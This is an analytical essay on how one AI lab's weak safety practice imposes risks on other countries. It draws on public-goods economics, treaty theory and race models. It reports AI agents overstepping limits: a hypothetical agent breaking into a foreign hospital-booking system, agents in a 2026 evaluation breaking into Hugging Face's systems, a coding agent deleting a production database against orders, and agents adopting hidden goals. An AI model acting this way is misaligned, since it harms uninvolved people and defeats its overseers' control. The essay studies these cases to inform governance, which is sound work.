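# Cross-border safety externalities in AI: how one lab's weak safety practice puts other countries at risk

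## The argument and what it assumes

A cross-border safety externality in artificial intelligence (AI) is harm, or a risk of harm, that a developer's safety choices impose on people in another country. Suppose a lab in country A is testing a new agent, an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Because the lab is in a hurry, it leaves the test machine connected to the internet and has nobody watching the logs overnight. The agent cannot finish its task by the permitted route, so it exploits a flaw in outside software and gets into the computers of a company that runs hospital bookings in country B. Clinics in B lose two days of appointments. The patients there never used the agent, and B's regulators had no authority over the test.

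Economists call the patients' loss an externality, which is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The event in A was a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acted in ways its developer or operator did not intend and could not promptly stop or correct. Such cases range from brief and minor to lasting and catastrophic. A lab's safety practice is what it does to prevent harm: testing, containment, monitoring, security, safeguards on released models and incident reporting. Country B could respond to the accident with bans or lawsuits. It could also try safety capacity-building, which means helping another country or lab gain the knowledge, staff, tools or institutions it needs to make AI safer.

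### The premises

The case for B taking an interest in A's safety practice, for B's own sake, runs through five premises.

1. Weak safety practice makes an accident more likely. The incident reports of 2026 and comparisons between labs bear on this.
2. Some accidents reach people in other countries. The same incident reports are the main evidence.
3. Those countries cannot fully shield themselves. The test is how much national regulation and the international law on cross-border harm can achieve.
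4. The lab and its government therefore take too little care by the world's standard. This is a prediction from economic theory, in particular from work on weakest-link goods (whose level the least careful contributor sets) and from models of technology races.
5. Other countries therefore gain by helping or pressing the lab and its government to do better. The closest evidence is the history of nuclear safety after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, along with the short record of cooperation on AI.

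Some invented figures show how the last two work. Suppose an extra month of testing costs the lab $10 million and lowers the chance of a $3 billion accident by one percentage point. The month saves the world $30 million in expected damage. If a tenth of the damage would fall on the lab and a further fifth on the rest of country A, the month is worth $3 million to the lab and $9 million to A as a whole. Neither the lab nor a government that counts only losses at home will spend $10 million on it. The rest of the world would save $21 million, so it could pay for the entire month and still gain $11 million.

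The result depends on how much of the damage falls in A. If half did, the month of testing would be worth $15 million to A, and its government would have reason to require it without prompting from abroad. If the accident were a hundred times as costly, A's share of the damage alone would justify the month of testing, and so would even the lab's share. For the very worst outcomes, the externality therefore explains why A might take less than the ideal level of care, but not why it would take almost none. That would need another explanation, such as a government that misjudges the risk or a lab that believes it is in a race. The case for helping also assumes that the money pays for testing the lab would not otherwise have done, and that the help does not let it build more dangerous systems sooner.

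Events in 2026 have already led to a dispute about the claim that weak practice causes accidents, although that claim looks like the safest of the five. That summer, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, drew two lessons in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The graver one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and sidelined the ordinary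 remedy of corporate liability.

If carelessness explains the accident, better practice already exists, and one lab can learn it from another. If the cause lies in training methods that careful labs also use, those labs will have accidents too and will have less to teach others. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) lean towards the first explanation. They write in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. By contrast, Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 as finding "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Both findings can be true, because known methods may make accidents rarer without ruling them out. The argument requires only that they make accidents rarer.

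### Four routes across a border

An agent with internet access can reach a server in any country, as the one in the hospital example did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect the danger: internet access, how critical the connected systems are, and what the agent has permission to do.

Harm also spreads through services used abroad. Banks and hospitals in B may build on a model run by a lab in A, and a fault in the model can then appear in all their applications at once. Such dependence is widespread. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, developers in the United States and China produced nearly nine in ten of the "notable" AI models of 2024.

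A model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, can leave the country if a thief copies them or the lab publishes them. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues warn that the risks then spread "internationally and irreversibly".

Competitive pressure can put B at risk even if no accident happens in A. A lab in A that skips tests can release its model sooner, and rivals in B that fear losing customers may cut their own testing to keep up. A failure may then happen at a lab in B whose managers would have preferred to be careful.

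Country B is more exposed through some of the four routes than others. It can set conditions on a foreign service before its hospitals buy it, and it can regulate its own labs, though this weakens their market position. It has much less control over a stolen model or an agent already inside a server. The claim that countries "cannot fully shield themselves" holds more strongly for agents and stolen weights than for services, so anyone who relies on it should specify the route.

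### Degrees of loss of control

Writers on the subject use "loss of control" for events of very different scale. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must have capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. They also report that experts disagree deeply about the future. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

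By September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report and co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that the OpenAI incident involved a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment, and that "all three came together in a real system". People stopped that incident, so it falls outside the narrow definition. It fits the wider one that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

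Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on preparedness for loss of control, compared existing definitions of loss of control and found that even the two with the broadest backing disagree. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control includes losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. That would cover a case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude this case because people regained control easily.

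They distinguished degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started). A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but people can contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the standard example. To separate a Deviation from Bounded loss of control, they borrowed a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more (about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation).

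Stix and colleagues then reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so all 12 lie well above the line, and four of them end in extinction. The hospital example, which makes the cross-border argument easiest to grasp, would be a Deviation, so the detailed scenarios describe far more damaging accidents.

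The scheme has two weaknesses here. It uses the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so its chart cannot distinguish a short, severe event from a slow, persistent one. It also assumes a United States setting by default. The United States can absorb a $1 billion loss that could be a national disaster in a small, poor country, so the same accident can count as a Deviation in the lab's country and as something much worse in the victims' country. The degrees are still useful because the premises hold better at some degrees than at others. The evidence that accidents can affect outsiders is strongest for small events, while the claim that the whole world has a stake in one lab's conduct rests mostly on large events that have not happened.

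### Who makes the argument

Governments took up the subject at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In their declaration, they stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report.

Scientists put the international side of the case more strongly in September 2024, at a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western researchers. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the Turing Award winners Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants, along with governance scholars such as Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as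 a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that loss of control or malicious use could bring "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". It concludes that, because the risk is global, AI safety is a global public good, meaning that it benefits all countries, none can be excluded from it, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. It asks governments to cooperate on the science and technology of AI safety, separately from their rivalry over capabilities.

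Their proposals include both the help and the pressure described in the final premise. National safety authorities would agree on emergency preparedness, including model registration and incident reporting, and an international body could eventually make market access conditional on meeting global standards. Developers of models above set capability thresholds would have to make a convincing case for safety before deployment. International funds would pay for independent safety research and for ways to verify what developers and states claim. In the text printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these funds would grow to a third of AI research and development. An archived version of the statement has only "a significant fraction".

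In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues argue that because many harms from AI fall on third parties, companies may have too little reason to prevent them, especially when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar choice, particularly when they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures. People often use AI systems far from where developers built them, so the harm may occur in a different country. Without strong coordination, states find it harder to deal with these cross-border externalities or with firms that relocate to avoid strict rules.

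The same account also lists drawbacks of coordination. Countries lose some sovereignty and some room to experiment with regulation, and they face long negotiations with countries that want different things. The account leaves open where coordination is necessary and makes no policy recommendations. It therefore supports the premises about exposure and incentives, but not the claim that others should step in.

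In the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio and colleagues go further, arguing that many of the risks to society as a whole can be addressed only by coalitions of companies or countries. They call research on managing those risks an "area of mutual interest", at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. Two days after the panel published that brief, Bengio told the members of the Security Council that they faced a threat none of them could contain alone (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

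This agreement is less independent than it seems, because Bengio had a leading part in nearly all of these efforts, and Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in the Venice meeting, advised on the International AI Safety Report and sat on the Singapore steering committee. The overlap does not make their view wrong, and the circle notably includes senior Chinese scientists. The documents show that a group of prominent researchers consistently holds this view, but do not measure how often accidents cross borders or whether outside help reduces them.

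### Loss of control and misuse

The Venice scientists named loss of control and malicious use in the same sentence, and the two are easy to confuse. In malicious use, a person directs an AI system towards harm, such as fraud or a cyberattack, and the system does what that person wants. In loss of control, the system departs from what its developer or operator intended. The two can overlap. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might design or instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI.

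Weak safety practice can lead both to people misusing a model and to a model causing harm that nobody asked for. A lab with poor security may lose its weights to thieves who then strip out the safeguards, and a lab that does not monitor its systems may miss a criminal customer or a straying agent. Other precautions work against only one of the two dangers. Training a model to refuse requests for malware does little about an agent that breaks into a server unasked during a test, and sealing off the test machine does nothing about a customer who wants help with a scam. A country that offers to improve a foreign lab's safety practice therefore has to know which danger it is trying to reduce, and it cannot learn this from a tally of AI incidents that mixes the two.

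## What the economics of public goods predicts

In the earlier example, the extra month of testing was an all-or-nothing choice, but labs more often choose how much care to take. A simple model shows how far their level of care falls short when much of the damage would occur abroad.

### How much care a country takes on its own

We can treat the lab and the government of country A as a single decision-maker that chooses a level of safety effort, x, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (enough to rule out an accident). An accident happens with probability p(1 − x), where p is the risk if A takes no precautions, and does damage D. Effort costs cx²/2, where c is a constant. Because x is squared, each further step costs more than the last. That fits most safety work. For example, paying specialists to hunt for every way out of a test machine costs more than disconnecting it from the internet.

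If A bears a share s of the damage, it wants to make this sum as small as possible:

s × p(1 − x) × D + cx²/2

A little more effort saves A money at the rate spD and costs it money at the rate cx, so A stops where the two rates are equal, at x = spD/c. If A counted the damage in every country, it would continue to x = pD/c. As long as both values are below the maximum of 1, A takes a fraction s of the care that would be best for the world, however likely or costly the accident is.

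If p is 0.1, D is $100 million, c is $20 million and s is 0.2, A chooses an effort of 0.1, while the best effort for the world as a whole is 0.5. The chance of an accident is then 9% instead of 5%. The table adds a middle case that counts the losses of a second country, B, as well as A's. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Whose losses count | Effort | Chance of accident | Cost of effort | Expected damage worldwide | Total |
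|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's only | 0.10 | 9% | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| A's and B's | 0.35 | 6.5% | 1.225 | 6.5 | 7.725 |
| Every country's | 0.50 | 5% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Moving from A's chosen level of precaution to the level that is best for the world would save $1.6 million overall. But A would be worse off, because it would spend another $2.4 million on precautions to avoid $0.8 million of damage at home. Even an entirely public-spirited country would accept a 5% risk of an accident, because further precautions would cost more than the damage they would prevent. The externality therefore accounts for four of the nine percentage points of risk under A's choice.

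### Paying for care abroad

If country B bears half the damage, A and B together bear 70% of it, and an effort of 0.35 minimizes their combined costs. If A makes that effort, B's expected losses fall from $4.5 million to $3.25 million, so B would pay up to $1.25 million for it. A's own costs, including precautions and expected damage at home, rise from $1.9 million to $2.525 million, so A needs at least $0.625 million in compensation. Any payment between $0.625 million and $1.25 million leaves both better off. The countries that bear the other 30% of the damage pay nothing, and their expected losses fall by $0.75 million.

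B has to be able to check what it is buying, or A can take the money and leave its effort at 0.1. The two countries also have to agree on what A would have done without the money, because a standing offer to pay for safety can reward a country for looking careless. If A announces that it will take no precautions at all unless B pays, and B believes it, B would pay up to $1.75 million and A would accept as little as $0.525 million. If they settle on the midpoint, A gets about $1.14 million, compared with $0.94 million when it started from its normal level of care.

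A rule that made A pay for all the damage it caused, at home and abroad, would avoid this. A's share would in effect become 1, so it would choose an effort of 0.5 without any subsidy. The case for subsidizing A is therefore strongest where no one can enforce such a rule across the border.

### Hirshleifer's island

When there are several labs in several countries, the outcome also depends on how their separate efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as donations to a fund do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules that matter in practice. He illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how high a dyke to build along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so the smallest contribution determines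 how well everyone is protected. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, because one success is enough for the whole community.

In the Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate* (2007), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies global public goods, discussed the different incentives and actors needed for asteroids, polio, climate change and international time. One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Polio can spread again as long as any country still has it. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, whoever makes them. A common system of time needs little more than agreement, because nobody gains much by keeping a different one.

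Hirshleifer's main result was that people undersupply a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under ordinary addition, and more severely under the best-shot rule. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook version of the island game that shows why. Two neighbours can each pay 1 to build, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both do. A neighbour who expects the other to build gains 1 by building and nothing by shirking, so has no reason to free-ride. But a neighbour who expects the other to shirk would lose 1 by building. Building together and not building at all are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither neighbour can do better by changing course alone. If the neighbours trust each other to build, they will do so without subsidies or enforcement.

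*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules in the laboratory. When players moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. When players submitted sealed bids at the same time, and so could not react to one another, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

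In later experiments, the good results held with two players and fairly well with three, but contributions in larger groups usually fell quickly to the minimum (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013, *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*). In the standard game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns 0.6, plus 0.2 times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 0.1 times their own number. Each player earns 1.3 if everyone picks 7 and 0.7 if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 while another picks 1 earns only 0.1.

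The effect of group size follows from the payoffs. Picking 1 earns 0.7 for certain. Picking 2 earns 0.8 if nobody else picks 1 and 0.6 otherwise, so it earns more on average only if the chance that everyone else goes above 1 is greater than 50%. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50% sure of that partner, while a player with seven others who choose independently needs to be about 91% sure of each. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, explain the collapse similarly. Once players allow for the possibility that others might make mistakes, playing safe is rational, and the group ends up in its worst equilibrium.

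Two remedies have partly worked. Cartwright and colleagues let one member of a four-player group choose publicly before the rest. Contributions rose in a significant number of groups but stayed low in most, and volunteers did no better as leaders than people picked at random. Caparrós and Finus describe an experiment in which players could form a team that set a common number by consensus. Players always tried to form teams and confirmed them about 90% of the time. The lowest number was then typically between 4 and 7, a large improvement but still short of the best outcome.

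There are more than three frontier labs, so if AI safety worked like the dykes of Anarchia, these results would suggest that good intentions will not last long without an agreement. Labs also find it harder to check on each other than the islanders do. A citizen of Anarchia can walk round the coast and look at the dykes, but a lab can see little of how another isolates its test machines or reads its logs.

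### Is AI safety a weakest-link good?

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and several AI policy groups find that each of the three rules applies to some part of AI safety. They treat shared standards for safety assessment as a joint effort that needs broad participation, because developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter regulation. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link case because countries need them wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, much as disease control needs surveillance everywhere. Their best-shot examples are research advances such as formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified.

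The weakest-link comparison gives the most direct reason to care about other countries' labs, but it's only partly right. Suppose two labs run independent risks of causing a catastrophe, one of 1% and the other of 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. Halving the larger risk lowers the total to 5.95%, while eliminating the smaller one lowers it only to 10%, so anyone with a limited budget should start with the riskier lab.

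On Anarchia, however, a citizen whose dyke is already higher than his neighbour's protects nobody by raising it further. In this example, the safer lab still helps everyone when it improves. Cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the combined risk by 0.90 points, while the same cut at the riskier lab lowers it by 0.99. When risks are small and independent, the combined risk is close to their sum, so the riskier lab matters more only because it has more risk to remove.

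Precautions against AI accidents of this kind therefore work more like contributions to a sum than like the dykes. This makes the outlook somewhat less bleak than the experiments suggest, because a careful lab's precautions keep nearly all their value when a competitor is careless. But it also removes Hirshleifer's reason for optimism. A lab that cuts corners can save money and still benefit from the safety that others provide, so labs again have an incentive to free ride, and care is under-supplied as in the basic model.

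Two cases do come close to the true weakest-link rule. The first is when one lab's risk is very high and the catastrophe can happen only once. If that lab's risk were 90%, cutting the safer lab's risk by one percentage point would lower the total by only 0.1 points, so perfecting the safer lab would achieve little while the other stayed as it was. The second case is the security of a dangerous model. If five labs hold models with the same hazardous ability, a thief needs to steal only the least secure one, and once its weights are public, security at the other four labs protects much less.

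The riskiest lab is also not necessarily the most careless. A lab with weak models might have a 50% chance of an accident that does $1 million of damage, for an expected loss of $0.5 million. A much more careful lab with powerful models might have a 2% chance of an accident costing $100 million, for an expected loss of $2 million. The second lab is the better target for help or pressure, even though its safety practice is better. A country that looks for the "weakest link" among less advanced labs may therefore miss the lab that poses the most risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, for example, belonged to OpenAI, one of the world's leading developers.

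Brooks raises a different difficulty, with the island example itself. A nervous citizen can build a second dyke along the inland edge of his property. If two people each own half of a square island, his dykes must then be as long as three sides of the island instead of two. This costs him 50% more, but he no longer floods when his neighbour neglects the coastal dyke. The neighbour also benefits from the wall along their shared border. The AI equivalent of the inner dyke would be better security in B's hospitals, or rules on which foreign services they may buy. The weakest-link argument applies only to the extent that such protection is impossible or too expensive.

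Brooks also calculates that the two owners build five sides' worth of dyke between them when each protects himself, but would need only four if they cooperated. Similarly, even where countries can defend themselves against one another's accidents, they may save money by preventing the accidents together. For example, it may cost less for a few labs to contain their AI agents better than for every hospital in the world to harden its network against escaped ones.

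Safety research itself is closer to the best-shot end. If one group discovers a reliable way to detect that an agent is hiding its aims, every lab can use the method. Hirshleifer's result predicts that under-supply will be worst in this case, because each country would rather wait for another to make the discovery. Concentrating funding on the strongest research groups does more to address this than aid to the weakest lab, which does little. Labs must still apply the discovery, though, and the weakest-link problem returns if some don't. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research also makes systems more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep it to themselves.

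### Aid, and who pays for it

In their work on development aid, Kanbur and Sandler argue that rich countries have a self-interested reason to help the weakest link. They gain most from aid when it keeps the poorest countries from becoming the source of global dangers such as new strains of disease. Donors can give money, or they can provide vaccines, equipment and trained staff directly. Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler compared the two approaches in 2002, according to *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016). A gift of money can raise the weakest country's contribution enough to benefit the donor too, particularly if the recipient can produce protection more cheaply than the donor. Gifts in kind can also raise the common level of protection.

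By the same logic, gifts in kind make sense where the donor can produce something more cheaply than the recipient, as is often the case with safety tools. A government institute that has already written a set of tests for dangerous behaviour can give another country a copy at almost no cost.

In the basic model, safety capacity-building of this sort can raise A's effort. Unconditional cash cannot, because A's choice of effort does not depend on how rich it is. Suppose B's tools and training halve the cost of effort, so that c falls from $20 million to $10 million. A then doubles its effort to 0.2, and the chance of an accident falls from 9% to 8%. This saves B $0.5 million in expected damage without a contract or inspectors. But the improvement is modest, and a gap remains because A has no more reason than before to care about harm abroad. With cheaper precautions, the best effort for the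 world as a whole would be 1.0, five times what A chooses.

Enforcement changes what a donor gets for its money. If an effective inspector already holds A to an effort of 0.35, tools that halve the cost of effort save A about $0.6 million but make B no safer, so B would have little reason to provide them. Before A has agreed to any inspection, the same tools are very useful to B in bargaining. Accepting the standard without help would leave A $0.625 million worse off than it is today, but accepting it with the tools would leave A only about $0.01 million worse off. In this model, a donor does best to offer help in exchange for a binding commitment and worst to give it after the commitment is secure.

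Even a worthwhile gift may not be made if several countries could make it. In *Funding global public goods*, Bayer and Urpelainen (2013) report that, outside unusual circumstances, it is hard to get donors to contribute because each wants the others to pay. They describe this as the central finding of a literature that includes work by Barrett and Sandler. In the basic model, suppose that a third country, C, bears the remaining 30% of the damage, and that whoever pays A gives it the least it will accept. B gains $0.625 million if it pays, but $0.75 million if C instead pays for the smaller improvement that suits C. C gains $0.225 million by paying and $0.75 million by letting B pay. Each would rather help A than see nobody help, but gains more if the other pays.

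If B is the only donor, the world still gets about 86% of the gain that full cooperation would bring, because B has the most at stake and buys most of the useful precautions. The danger is that both donors hold out and A gets nothing. It would help if rich countries combined their aid in a common pool instead of each financing its own projects, as Kanbur and Sandler propose. Donors would still be tempted to contribute little, but they could use the pool to make their contributions conditional on one another's.

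Caparrós and Finus asked in their 2016 paper when countries would sign a treaty on a weakest-link good and stay in it. Each country has a level of protection it would choose for everyone, and the country with the lowest preferred level can veto anything higher. A treaty that raises the common level must therefore make that country do more than it wants to, at a cost greater than its own benefit. That country would leave, so without payments between members, no treaty that raises protection is stable. With payments, there is always a stable treaty that raises protection, because members can give each country what it would get by leaving plus a share of the remaining gains.

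Whether all countries can be kept in a treaty depends on how the value they place on protection is distributed among them. Suppose three countries value each unit of common protection at 1, 1 and 5, and each pays half the square of the level it provides. Without a treaty the level is 1. The best level for the three together is about 2.3, which yields a total net benefit of 8.17. If any member leaves, the level drops back to 1, so the three need a combined net benefit of only 5.5 to be willing to stay, and the treaty holds. If the values are instead 1, 3 and 3, their sum is the same, and so are the best level and the total net benefit. But if one of the more ambitious countries leaves, the other two still have reason to raise the level to 2, and the leaver benefits without helping to pay the least ambitious country. The three would therefore need a combined 8.5 to stay, which is more than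 the treaty produces.

Inequality between countries can therefore help keep a treaty stable. Caparrós and Finus found that treaties are most stable when most countries have similar ambitions and one or two want far more, since these few will pay to keep the rest in. In 2020 they saw this pattern in pandemic control, where a few rich countries could afford strong measures and many poorer ones could not. But they also found that a treaty tends to bring the smallest gains under the same patterns that make it stable.

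The analogy with AI is awkward. In pandemics, the weakest link is usually a poor country and the natural donor is a rich one. But the labs that build the most capable AI models are mostly in the United States and China, which don't need money from other countries. A small country exposed to their accidents could hardly pay the United States to supervise its labs more closely, and it may not be able to afford a sum that would change a lab's plans. It can instead offer information, test results from its own safety institute, or access to its market. The standard theory of aid fits better where a rich government with a strong safety institute helps a newer developer in another country, but most of the danger may lie in other cases. The treaty results above apply only to the weakest-link parts of the problem, because the combined risk from several small risks is close to their sum. Caparrós and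 Finus note that for goods whose contributions add up, stable agreements typically include few countries, because countries do well by staying outside.

### Whose responsibility?

Blomquist and colleagues think it can be useful to call AI safety a global public good, as the Venice scientists did, but they worry that the label could make responsibility less clear. Today people commonly regard safety as the responsibility of the leading labs and their host states, which gives those few actors a clear duty to act. If all countries must provide safety for all, that duty may become so diffuse that no particular actor is at fault when it goes unmet.

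A simple example gives this worry some support. If eleven countries each had one lab, and one lab had a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe while the others had a 0.1% risk each, eliminating all ten small risks would lower the total by about 0.9 percentage points. Reducing the large risk from 10% to 9% would lower it by slightly more. A programme that divided its help evenly among the eleven countries would look fair and cooperative, but most of its help would go to labs that pose little of the risk.

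Blomquist and colleagues also expect the label to cause problems for companies and poorer countries. A company that must share its safety advances but pay for them alone may invest less in them. Governments of developing countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their access to AI, just as many feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries. Climate negotiators responded to that fear with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties, but different ones. A similar division for AI would place the heaviest duties on the states that host frontier labs.

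They suggest starting with national or regional rules. Nuclear, aviation and food safety rules all began that way, often after a local accident, and became international later. This approach keeps it clear who must do what. It works less well for the cross-border externality, because in the basic model a national regulator that counts only national losses will stop at an effort of 0.1, however competent it is.

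Models of efficiency cannot settle who ought to pay. A payment from B and a rule that makes A liable can both lead to more care, but the payment puts the cost on the potential victims, while liability puts it on the source of the danger. Many people would find it perverse for patients in B to subsidise a lab that might harm them. They may still prefer paying to an accident, but calling the payment a contribution to a public good does not address their objection.

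### Would self-interest be enough?

As the month of testing showed, a country's own share of a large enough loss can justify precautions without help or pressure from abroad. In the basic model, with the other figures unchanged, full precautions are best for the world once the possible damage reaches $200 million, but A would stop at an effort of 0.2. At $1 billion, A's fifth of the damage is enough for A to take full precautions too. The gap is widest for medium-sized accidents, which are serious for the world but tolerable for A.

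That threshold is reassuring only if precautions are cheap. In the example, ruling out the accident costs $10 million. If it meant holding back a profitable model for a year, the cost would be far higher, and the damage at which A would act alone would rise in proportion. Real precautions also leave some risk, so A could always do more, and it will always value the next step at less than the world does.

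A's government and A's lab also face different losses. The owners of a company can't lose more than the company is worth. If A's lab is worth $10 million, it will, if left to itself, choose an effort of 0.05, whether the accident would cost $100 million or $100 billion. National self-interest therefore protects foreigners only where the government knows enough and has the authority to make its labs act on that interest.

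The government may also misjudge the danger. Suppose the damage would be $1 billion and the true risk without precautions is 10%, but officials in A believe it is 1%. They will choose an effort of 0.1, although 1.0 would best serve A's own interests. Convincing evidence would be enough to correct this mistake, without a foreign subsidy, so other countries that suspect such an error have strong reason to support shared testing and incident reports.

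Blomquist and colleagues examine the self-interest argument using the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which one or a few states may have enough at stake to supply a public good whatever the others do. A great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and everybody else would benefit. Smaller countries would have little incentive to add much. *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, a study of the national pledges made for the Paris climate conference, found signs of this behaviour, which it calls "cheap riding". In AI this need not matter much, as long as the countries with the most at stake also have the labs.

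But a great power with a leading lab can gain from speed as well as lose from accidents. Blomquist and colleagues caution that when such powers decide separately, each may push the others to go faster. A government that weighs its own losses correctly might then still take too little care, because it expects a rival to benefit from its caution.

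## What models of technology races predict

A lab has more to lose from caution when a rival is rushing, because an extra month of testing may mean losing its lead as well as money. Models of technology races predict how far safety falls as a result, and what makes the fall larger or smaller.

### Safety as the price of winning

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of this problem that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. For example, a team with a capability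 of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3, and loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80%, whereas it would have been 40% if the first team had won.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

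Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en). If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

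When every team can see the others' capabilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the second team gains nothing by reducing its own safety to overtake the leader. Suppose that e is 1 and a lab in country B leads one in country A by 0.6. B's lab chooses a safety level of 0.6. If A's lab then narrows the gap to 0.2, B's lab cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%, even though B's lab is as competent as before.

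The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a few cases. A larger μ means that ability matters more in the race and cutting corners on safety matters less.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
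| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. For example, with e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

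### Secrecy and luck

The most surprising result is in the column for complete ignorance, where the risk is never higher than in the other columns. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. The information in the model concerns how capable each team is, so the result is not a strong argument against shared testing and incident reports, which might correct a government's mistaken view of the danger. A rival may learn something about capability from a report on how an agent escaped from a test machine, but would mostly learn about the danger.

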